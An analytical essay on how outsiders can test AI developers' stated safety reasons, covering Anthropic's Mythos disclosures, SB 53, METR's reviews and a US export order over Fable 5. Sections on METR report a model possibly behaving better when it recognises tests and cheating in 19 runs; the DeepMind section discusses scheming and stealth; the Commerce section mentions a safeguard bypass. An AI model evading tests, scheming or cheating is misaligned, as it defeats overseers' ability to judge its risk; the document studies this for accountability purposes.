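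### Was Anthropic late with its Mythos assessment?

Vague promises are common, but some are precise enough for outsiders to check. An online post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, checked Anthropic's compliance with two clauses of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, using only documents that the company had published.

The first clause applies "when we publicly deploy" a model that Anthropic considers significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report. Anthropic must then publish a discussion of how the model affects that report's analysis. Under the second clause, Anthropic has 30 days to publish such a discussion after "determining" that an internally deployed model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models.

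Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February 2026, and Anthropic published the Alignment Risk Update with the system card on 7 April. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks by then, according to the announcement. Anthropic wrote in the risk update that it had given the model first to staff and then to a small set of outside customers.

| Clause | How one reads it | When the discussion was due | Was 7 April on time? |
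|---|---|---|---|
| Public deployment | Any release outside Anthropic counts | When the first partners got access, some weeks earlier | No |
| Public deployment | Only the wider release to more than 40 further organisations counts | 7 April, if they got access that day | Yes |
| Public deployment | Only general availability counts | Not yet | Yes |
| Internal deployment | Anthropic found the model in scope by 8 March | Before 7 April | No |
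| Internal deployment | Anthropic found it in scope after 8 March | 7 April or later | Yes |
| Internal deployment | Anthropic never found it in scope | Never | Yes |

According to the post, Anthropic probably broke the first clause, while the second case is unclear. The first judgement rests on Anthropic's system card, which quoted the rule about significantly more capable models and applied it to Mythos Preview. This suggests that Anthropic regarded the April release as a public deployment, although that release was also limited to chosen organisations. If giving the model to 40 more organisations was public, giving it to some of the world's largest technology companies a few weeks earlier should have been public too.

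The author imagines Anthropic replying that only the wider April release counted, and finds that distinction unprincipled. Anthropic could better defend itself by saying that neither release was public, since ordinary customers couldn't use the model. This fits the usual meaning of "public", although Anthropic's own wording in the system card makes it somewhat awkward. Applying the rule on 7 April doesn't prove that the rule already applied, because a company can publish a discussion before it has to. The post makes a good case that the policy needed a definition, but a weaker case that Anthropic violated the policy.

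The author asked Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's own model, about the second clause, and its answer was that there was a strong case that Mythos Preview should have been in scope. Anthropic had rated the risk as higher than for earlier models and had written that the new model could significantly affect its previous assessment. The author was less sure, because a risk can be higher than before and still very low, and the policy doesn't define "significant". The policy also doesn't say when Anthropic must decide whether a model is in scope, so a company can delay the deadline by delaying that decision.

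Outsiders could settle almost everything else from public documents, which gave the rule, the date of internal use, an approximate date for outside access and the date of publication. They still needed a definition to settle the first clause. For the second, they needed to know whether and when Anthropic made its determination. Anthropic could have provided both without revealing any of its advisers' recommendations.

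California's SB 53 raises a similar question, and violations carry penalties. The law requires a transparency report by the time a company deploys a model, and making the model available to even one third party for use counts as deployment. The early access would not count if its main purpose was to evaluate the model. Anthropic called it a "research access program", which suggests evaluation, but the partners' use of the model to secure their own software suggests otherwise. The agreements with the partners might settle this, but they aren't public.

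A breach of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't automatically violate SB 53, because Anthropic, like OpenAI, wrote a separate framework to comply with the law. Companies that do this can keep their more ambitious promises in the voluntary document, and the statute sets no specific penalty for breaking them.

Readers can also compare a document with its earlier versions. In the Alignment Risk Update it first published on 7 April, Anthropic wrote that it would have to accelerate its work to keep risks low and believed it had "an achievable path to doing so". Three days later it revised this to say that it believed it had an achievable path to "significant improvement", at least for the kinds of misbehaviour it had found in Mythos Preview. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the passage concerns those problems and not all future alignment risks. It didn't mention changing "keep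 risks low" to "significant improvement", which is a weaker claim even for those problems.

The same revision clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of a monitoring system. Both changes made the document more accurate, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a changelog. But readers would have needed to keep the first version to see how much Anthropic had scaled back its claim about future risk.

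### Does liability make reasons more accurate?

SB 53 forbids any frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions, so an executive who sincerely repeated a test result that any competent engineer would have doubted might still be liable.

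A company could break the ban as easily by exaggerating a danger to justify withholding a model as by hiding a danger to justify releasing one. The ban also covers statements about models the company never deploys, even though the company has no duty to say anything about them.

The ban on false claims about catastrophic risk is narrow. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escape its developer's or user's control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that a criminal supervises closely seems to fall outside this definition, so a false claim about the danger that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview might not break the ban.

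Motives are even harder to test. If a company holds back a dangerous model because it lacks chips but says it did so for safety, its statement about the danger is still true. A prosecutor would have to argue that the company misled people about how it manages risk, and would need internal records to prove it. The good-faith exception could help the prosecutor, because to show good faith, a company may have to produce some of the advice it would rather keep private.

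Even a successful case would cost a large company little. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, cut from $10 million during the bill's passage. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large developers. In California, a smaller developer that makes a false statement about catastrophic risk therefore breaks the law but faces no penalty under the state's penalty clause. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties in California, and New York's act creates no right for private citizens to sue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as closely modelled on the other two.

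Securities law is a more serious threat to publicly traded companies, such as Google's parent Alphabet or, since November 2026, Anthropic. If a false statement about safety inflated the share price of a $500 billion company by 2%, its shares would be overpriced by about $10 billion in total. Investors could claim less than that in damages, since few shares change hands at the inflated price, but the damages could still be hundreds of times California's maximum penalty.

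Under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, a company may not misstate a material fact or omit one needed to keep its other statements from being misleading. Investors generally have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. But the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024) that the provision on misleading statements doesn't cover pure silence. A company with mixed motives is therefore fairly safe if it mentions both the weak safeguards and the missing chips, or if it gives no reason. Mentioning only the safeguards is riskier, at least if investors would care about the chips.

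Developers can also reduce their legal risk by giving only general assurances, which courts often consider too vague to mislead a reasonable investor. Shareholders of Goldman Sachs sued over statements such as "our clients' interests always come first". In 2021 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to consider how generic the statements were when deciding whether they had affected the share price, and an appeals court later ruled that the shareholders couldn't sue as a class. A lawyer who knows the case would therefore prefer "we take safety seriously" to "our classifiers block 99% of attacks" in a press release.

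Fear of lawsuits can also lead companies to disclose more when the law rewards detail. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) examines the warnings about business risks in American companies' annual reports. While these warnings were voluntary, companies facing a greater risk of lawsuits listed more risks, updated them more and described them in more readable language. Federal law gave them a reason to do this by protecting forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. After the Securities and Exchange Commission made the warnings compulsory in 2005, the other companies largely caught up. The study offers little evidence about claims that something works, which are riskier to write than warnings about what might go wrong.

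The law treats opinions differently, which matters more for confidential advice. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement, such as Anthropic's S-1, can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. One of the Court's examples was a company that says its conduct is lawful despite its lawyers' contrary advice. But a company wouldn't normally have to disclose that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues approved.

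The same reasoning should apply to safety advisers. If Anthropic had written in its filing that it believed its safeguards were adequate, after its experts had formally advised that they were not, shareholders would have had a plausible claim. An ordinary dissent would probably not have been enough to support one. So a confident opinion in a registration statement is modest evidence that the company's advisers didn't reject it outright, and better evidence than the same opinion in a blog post.

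Liability probably makes the specific facts that a company has already decided to publish more accurate. It does less for stated motives, which are hard to disprove, and it gives cautious lawyers a reason to remove the details that would make a claim testable. Requiring companies to publish particular figures would limit such removals. If SB 53 required companies to report how many attempts were made to get past their safeguards and how many succeeded, a company could no longer protect itself by writing only that its safeguards were robust, and it would be easier to prove that what it published was false.

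## Reviewers who may see the confidential material

Illinois won't require developers to show unredacted documents to an auditor until 2028, but a developer can already choose to show them to an external evaluator. The evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement, reads the documents, and publishes a judgment without revealing the confidential details.

Such a judgment is useful only if the reviewer would have written something different had the company's reason been false. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's published reason matches what its advisers told it. If a reviewer would confirm the match 95% of the time when it exists and 20% of the time when it doesn't, a confirmation raises the reader's confidence to 83%. If the company chose which documents the reviewer saw, the rate of false confirmations might be 60%, and a confirmation would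 then raise confidence only to 61%. Readers therefore need to know the terms of a review as well as its verdict.

### Four attestations

Reviewers can vouch for at least four different things, and a favourable headline rarely makes clear which.

| What the reviewer attests | What the reviewer needs to see | Has a reviewer of an AI developer published one? |
|---|---|---|
| The facts are right | Test data, the model itself, staff who can answer questions | In part |
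| The argument holds | The full argument, for which the public version is sometimes enough | Yes, usually with objections |
| The redactions are fair | The document with and without its redactions | Yes |
| The published reason matches the internal advice | The advisers' recommendations, any dissents and a record of the decision | No known case |

A company could limit its redactions to real trade secrets and still publish a report full of mistakes. It could also publish an accurate, well-argued report after doing the opposite of what its advisers recommended. The public would learn about the confidential advice only from the fourth attestation, and even that wouldn't prove the stated reason was decisive.

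### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has described its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in enough detail for readers to follow each step. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to take harmful actions on their own that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Both models were already public, so the review could test that argument but couldn't affect their release.

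On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team the draft report with its proposed redactions. The team could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also gave them sample data from its tests, the internal evidence behind its ruling that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its capability thresholds, and a draft critique of the report by its own Stress-Testing Team. The critique is the closest of these materials to confidential advice, although it was about the report's quality rather than whether to release a model.

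METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist". The company had to confirm each statement on it or explain why it couldn't. One statement was that Anthropic had not withheld anything researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. METR asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees read the answers, which makes a false answer riskier. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, and Anthropic advertised for volunteers. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but this was a weak check because it had interviewed only one person by the time it published.

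Asking for details worked better. Anthropic first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure might teach a model to hide its motives. When METR asked for more, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This could have happened without anyone lying. Other claims remained unverified, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power it had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model.

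METR agreed that the risk was low. In March 2026 it reached a similar conclusion about a newer model, Opus 4.6, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), but this time it had two major disagreements with Anthropic. It thought that Opus 4.6 might behave better in tests because it recognised them as tests, and that Anthropic had given very limited evidence of what the model couldn't do. METR's own testing also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, though METR had not checked the two models in the same way.

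METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence about whether the model is dangerous, but Anthropic couldn't have had it on the day of release, so it doesn't help to show that Anthropic had adequate grounds for its decision. A reviewer who starts after the release can easily end up assessing whether the model is dangerous when the public wanted to know whether the developer had adequate grounds to release it.

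### The survey of sixteen employees

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows a wider gap between reaching a correct conclusion and having adequate grounds for it. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model had scored close to the maximum on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Its most important question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months.

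The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%. METR also objected to the wording, which introduced the survey as a way of ruling the capability in or out and asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

Five employees at first gave a different answer, which Anthropic disclosed in its system card. Anthropic contacted them and later wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR thought it would be accurate to write that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't answer directly.

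METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence, and published both its original review and an updated one that assumed the correction. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the original. In the updated version, METR dropped the miscount from its objections and said it had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence. Someone who read only the update's summary could miss that METR had caught a mistake, although an appendix explains it.

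This is the closest any of these reviews came to the fourth attestation. METR compared a published statement about what employees believed with the company's private account of their answers, and the two didn't match. It could report the mismatch without naming anyone or publishing the survey. But METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it couldn't directly check whether Anthropic had pressed anyone to change an answer, though it had no reason to think so.

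METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. But it judged Anthropic's published evidence inadequate to establish that conclusion. A journalist could honestly report this as "METR agrees with Anthropic" or "METR finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate", and readers would get opposite impressions.

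### Judging the redactions

METR has given the third attestation twice. It asked what kind of text Anthropic had removed, whether the public explanation was right, whether the removal balanced Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any disagreement. In 2025 it found the redactions fairly small, properly marked and justified on balance. It also recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the hidden information about how its models differ. Anthropic did, which made the report more informative while keeping the sensitive figures private.

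The 2026 report on Opus 4.6 had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four of them to intellectual property, but METR found that one of those four contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. The difference would matter in a document covered by SB 53, because that law's exception for trade secrets is narrower. METR accepted all five redactions overall, though it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

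A review of redactions covers only what a company wrote down and then removed, so a company doesn't need to redact an awkward result that never appears in the draft. During both 2026 reviews, METR received private information that the reports left out, and it did not assess whether leaving it out was appropriate. The report on automated research had no redactions for METR to judge, even though it relied substantially on non-public evidence. A company could therefore receive a favorable verdict on its redactions because it had left more out of the draft to begin with.

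### Reviewing DeepMind's argument from outside

Reviewers can do a lot with a public document alone. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., April 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). Six reviewers worked about one day a week for three months. They relied on published material, except that DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

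DeepMind's argument has two premises. The first is that a scheming model needs both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If both are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind supported the second premise with tests, which the reviewers praised as thoughtful.

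The reviewers first read the paper separately and noted their concerns. They then used Assurance 2.0, a method from other safety-critical industries. A reviewer breaks an argument into claims and searches each step for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn it. They also made their own list of ways the model might cause harm, so that they could compare it with DeepMind's, and developed the most promising counterarguments in full.

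The reviewers' strongest objections were to the first premise. DeepMind had argued that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. DeepMind described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph based on an analogy with human employees. They offered two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

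The CrowdStrike case is good evidence that ordinary controls can miss a single disastrous change. Knight Capital is a weaker example, because the reviewers had defined severe harm as a loss above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident, and the firm lost less than half the financial threshold. Both cases were also accidents. They show that a model with the right access wouldn't need much stealth if its sabotage looked like an honest mistake, but not how likely a model is to get such an opportunity.

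The safety case didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition. The safety case also applied to "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant deployment to a research team or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research. If it was only research, even a perfect safety case wouldn't show why the company released the model.

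Many of their recommendations would make a stated reason easier to test. They want developers to give reviewers:

- the purpose of the safety case and the decision it supports;
- definitions of the harm, the system and the setting in which people will use it;
- the analysis the developer used to identify dangers;
- how long the argument should remain valid, and what observation would invalidate it.

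The last of these matters because DeepMind, like its competitors, is trying to give its models some of the abilities that the argument assumes they lack. Reviewers should analyse the risks themselves before accepting the developer's analysis. The team also tried to calculate how strongly each piece of evidence supported each claim, and found the exercise instructive but the results not directly useful.

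This review is almost the reverse of METR's. The six reviewers had no private data, so they tested the argument more systematically than the facts. Their most serious objections did not depend on such data. A developer that publishes a complete argument therefore gets some of the benefit of a confidential review without giving anyone access to its files.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing external evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that the evaluators should have "editorial independence". But according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the negotiations said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic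 replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic may redact their reports, and they may publicly challenge the redactions. METR is in the third, which gives evaluators similar publication rights and employee-like access.

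METR's staff can probably read many internal recommendations. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. These exclusions cover lawyers' advice but don't obviously cover a safety adviser's dissent. METR might still miss a memo that went only to the chief executive.

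Neither account mentions a right to attend the meetings where executives make release decisions. METR could perhaps learn afterwards what happened by reading documents and asking people, though meeting records often omit the most interesting part. It is allowed to publish findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices without consent, and a finding that a published reason misrepresented the internal advice would seem to fall under practices. METR is therefore the first external evaluator that appears able to give the fourth attestation. The two reviews METR lists from the following weeks, dated 20 October and 5 November, cover the sections on misalignment and automated research in Anthropic's August risk report, not a release decision.

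The other evaluators' position is less clear. In October SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, was in the first tier and needed approval to publish. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, was at an early stage with limited rights. By 30 November, Johnson reported that Anthropic had embedded METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access". Anthropic may have widened SecureBio's and Accenture's access in the six weeks between, as it had said it would consider doing for SecureBio, or it may have used one phrase for three different arrangements. Employee-like access doesn't by itself include the right to publish.

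OpenAI had not presented a plan for embedded evaluators by mid-October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. OpenAI did not mention the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations when it described access in its November agreements.

### Choosing and paying the reviewer

Developers choose their own reviewers, and a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same problem, and there the client also pays the auditor. METR avoids the payment problem by taking no money from AI companies. It relies on donations, and reported commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026. But it still depends on the companies for access.

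Accenture, however honest and competent, would be a poor choice to attest that Anthropic had given the real reason for a decision. Clubic reports that Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no stake in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together.

Companies have some reason to be selective about reviewers. A reviewer needs unusual expertise and can leak secrets, deliberately or not. METR also works with Anthropic's competitors. It restricts which models' transcripts its own researchers can see (METR, 2026), but it had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. In the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

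Someone other than management could choose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public's interest in the company, can request an external review of the August risk report. It had not done so when thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to use this power at least for the next report. A reviewer appointed by the trust would have less reason to please the executives whose reasons they were checking.

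### Vetoes and silence

Anthropic could have blocked either of METR's 2026 reviews. It removed nothing from the one on automated research. For the other, METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR also had permission throughout to tell the public that a review was under way, which made the veto much less useful. Suppose the company in the invented example with the careful reviewer vetoes every review that doesn't confirm its reason. A published confirmation still raises confidence to 83%, because the veto doesn't change what a favourable review means. But if readers know about the review and it never appears, their confidence should fall to about 6%.

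Readers learn nothing from a review they don't know about. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot across several companies in which a participant could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Participants could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR states that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Sato made a similar point about METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR had cut details of the assurance checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning from that evaluation. According to Sato, none of the cuts changed METR's conclusions or tone.

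A veto can do more damage if the reviewer softens a report to avoid it, since readers then see a favourable review that isn't quite honest. There is no evidence that METR did this for Anthropic, and its blunt verdict on the employee survey suggests it didn't. Changing a report's emphasis is harder to defend than removing a secret. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, in *Контроль замість безпеки*, reports that OpenAI removed non-public data from the final report on the Hugging Face attack and also altered its structure, tone and emphasis. The researchers maintained that the main conclusions had survived.

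### Time, scope and levels of assurance

METR spent about three weeks on its first review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, from receiving the draft to submitting its own text for approval. Embedded staff have more time but also far more to read. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. Bank examiners also have legal powers and don't need the bank's invitation.

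Six people are too few to check everything Anthropic does, but they could check one release decision, because the file would probably contain only a few reports, a recommendation and some messages. John Strand, of Black Hills Information Security, told the same magazine that this was exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both men work for security companies that might benefit from more outside testing, so neither is disinterested.

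The reviews' narrow scope is a more serious limitation for testing stated reasons. Anthropic asked METR whether its risk reports were sound, and METR answered, but Anthropic didn't ask whether the reports had determined any decision. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed broader audits, in which auditors would also examine how a company makes its safety decisions.

METR's early reviews seem to fit the lowest of that proposal's four levels of assurance, since they depended on written answers that METR could only partly verify. Its embedded team may be able to reach a higher level. But even then, auditors could rigorously verify a company's test results without ever looking at what its advisers recommended.

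The fourth attestation might need only a paragraph. The reviewer would confirm that it had read the advisers' recommendation and any written dissents, and say whether the published reason was consistent with them. Before the review began, the company would have to agree that the reviewer could publish either answer. The attestation would also inhibit advisers' candour less than publishing their advice would, because they would be writing for only one more reader, who would have promised not to quote them.

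## Government decisions and secret grounds

An external evaluator sees only what a company agrees to show it, but a judge can order a government agency to hand over its file. American judges are reluctant to order agencies to disclose the advice itself, but over about eighty years they have developed ways to test an agency's stated reason while leaving most of its deliberation private. Outsiders with no legal powers can use some of these methods.

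### How courts test a government's reason

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court judged an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave when it made the order. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from converting shares they bought during the company's reorganisation, citing court-made rules about managers' duties. The Court found that those rules didn't support the order and refused to uphold it on other grounds. Officials therefore can't substitute a better reason during a lawsuit, but they can reconsider the decision and give a new one. The Commission did this and reached the same result with a better explanation, which the Court accepted in 1947.

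*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) added that the reason must fit the evidence. Regulators had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because manufacturers planned to install belts that people could detach. The Court found the decision arbitrary, partly because the regulators had never considered requiring airbags alone. Outsiders apply the same test when they ask why a company didn't choose a limited release.

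Neither test covers the officials' motives. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), about a highway through a park in Memphis, allows judges to question officials about their thinking but discourages it. If the officials made formal findings when they decided, a challenger must make "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before they can be questioned. If they made no findings, their testimony may be the only way to learn their reason. The Court refused to rely solely on statements the government had offered that were written for the lawsuit.

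The Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for a decision as contrived in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had announced in March 2018 that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the question in December 2017 because it needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

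Several states and other opponents sued. In June 2018 Ross added a memo to the record that differed from his first account. In it he acknowledged that he had begun considering the question soon after taking office and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The trial judge saw enough signs of bad faith to order more documents and testimony, and the government agreed that over 12,000 more pages belonged in the record.

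Those pages showed that Ross had started work on the question about a week into his tenure, with no hint of interest in voting rights. His staff tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers made one only after Ross had contacted the Attorney General, and the department then declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data.

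Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a majority of five, held that the evidence before Ross could reasonably support asking the question. He also wrote for a different majority of five, which held that the voting rights explanation didn't match what Ross had done and sent the decision back. The government soon dropped the question.

The stated reason had therefore passed a check of the published argument and failed only when compared with the internal record. The Court never decided what the real reason was. It also accepted that officials may have unstated reasons alongside the stated one, so it would probably have upheld a decision made from mixed motives. A government that withheld a dangerous model partly for safety and partly to please an ally would be in a much stronger position than Ross was.

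### Advice that an agency can keep private

Agencies can usually keep such internal discussion from the public under the deliberative process privilege, which protects candour. The privilege covers material that officials wrote before a decision and as part of making it. It generally does not cover facts that the agency can separate from the discussion. Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applies the privilege to requests from the public, although since 2016 it has not covered deliberations 25 or more years old. In a lawsuit about the decision itself, a judge can override the privilege if the need for the evidence is strong enough.

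The Supreme Court limited the privilege in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). Sears wanted memos from the lawyers who decide whether to bring complaints before the National Labor Relations Board. The Court ordered the agency to disclose memos explaining why the lawyers would not bring a complaint, because those memos ended the matter and were the agency's final position. It let the agency withhold memos that led to a complaint, because those cases were only beginning. It also held that an agency loses the privilege for a memo by expressly adopting it or incorporating it by reference in a final opinion.

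Officials have a reason to be vague, because merely agreeing with advice isn't enough to lose the privilege. An official who announces, "We are restricting this model for the reasons in our testers' memo of 10 June", may have to publish the memo, unless another exemption protects it. Saying only "We evaluated the risks" probably wouldn't create that obligation.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

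On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, later sued for related records, and its *Complaint* (2026) puts the shutdown ninety minutes after the order.

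| Date in 2026 | What happened | What officials gave as the reason |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 | No government decision |
| 12 June | Commerce sent its letter at 5:21 pm, and Anthropic disabled both models | National security, without details |
| 16 June | Bloomberg published the letter | Nothing further |
| 26 June | Commerce allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 | "Significant progress" and appropriate safeguards |
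| 30 June | Commerce withdrew the controls | Its evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide | Nothing further |
| July | A Commerce official answered questions in Congress | An evaluation of the risks of the model's dissemination |

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Until Bloomberg published the letter, outsiders had to guess its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* named the right statute, the Export Control Reform Act, but described a power over activities related to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce cited a regulation on military intelligence and a provision allowing interim controls on emerging technology.

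The order did not fit the regulation well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, while the order covered foreign nationals everywhere. It is also doubtful that someone who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export, because the model never leaves Anthropic's servers. Commerce could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions and training another model on the answers.

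Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary or identify any military intelligence use that the models made possible, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). It therefore left out the most important parts of a reason, the factual claim and the inference, and gave readers only a legal standard that seemed to have been written for a different problem.

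In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic supplied a reason on the government's behalf, writing that officials seemed worried about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws. It added that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

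David Sacks, who had by then left his post as the White House's AI adviser, gave a more alarming account. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious bypass, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. An investor stands to lose money by reporting such a flaw, so Amazon is more likely to have taken it seriously, though it could still have misjudged the flaw.

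In both accounts, somebody found a bypass, but the accounts differ on how much it let people do. An outside tester could settle much of this difference by giving several public models the same task and comparing the results. Naming the flaws would have done little harm if Anthropic was right that they were minor and already known. If Sacks was right, publishing the demonstration could have been dangerous, but the government could still have stated how severe the flaws were and how other models performed.

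Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, gave the fullest official explanation in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he told a House committee the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns beforehand. When pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and argued that the law didn't require them to.

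Kessler said where the supporting evidence should be, but not what it showed. The answer also doesn't establish that CAISI's assessment came before the letter. A dated one-page summary would have provided this information without revealing how the bypass worked.

The order also fit the apparent concern poorly, because American criminals could use a bypass as easily as foreign ones. An innocent explanation is that Commerce could impose export controls within hours, and officials may have expected Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone. But in that case the restriction on foreigners was a way to get a general recall, and Commerce should have defended the recall.

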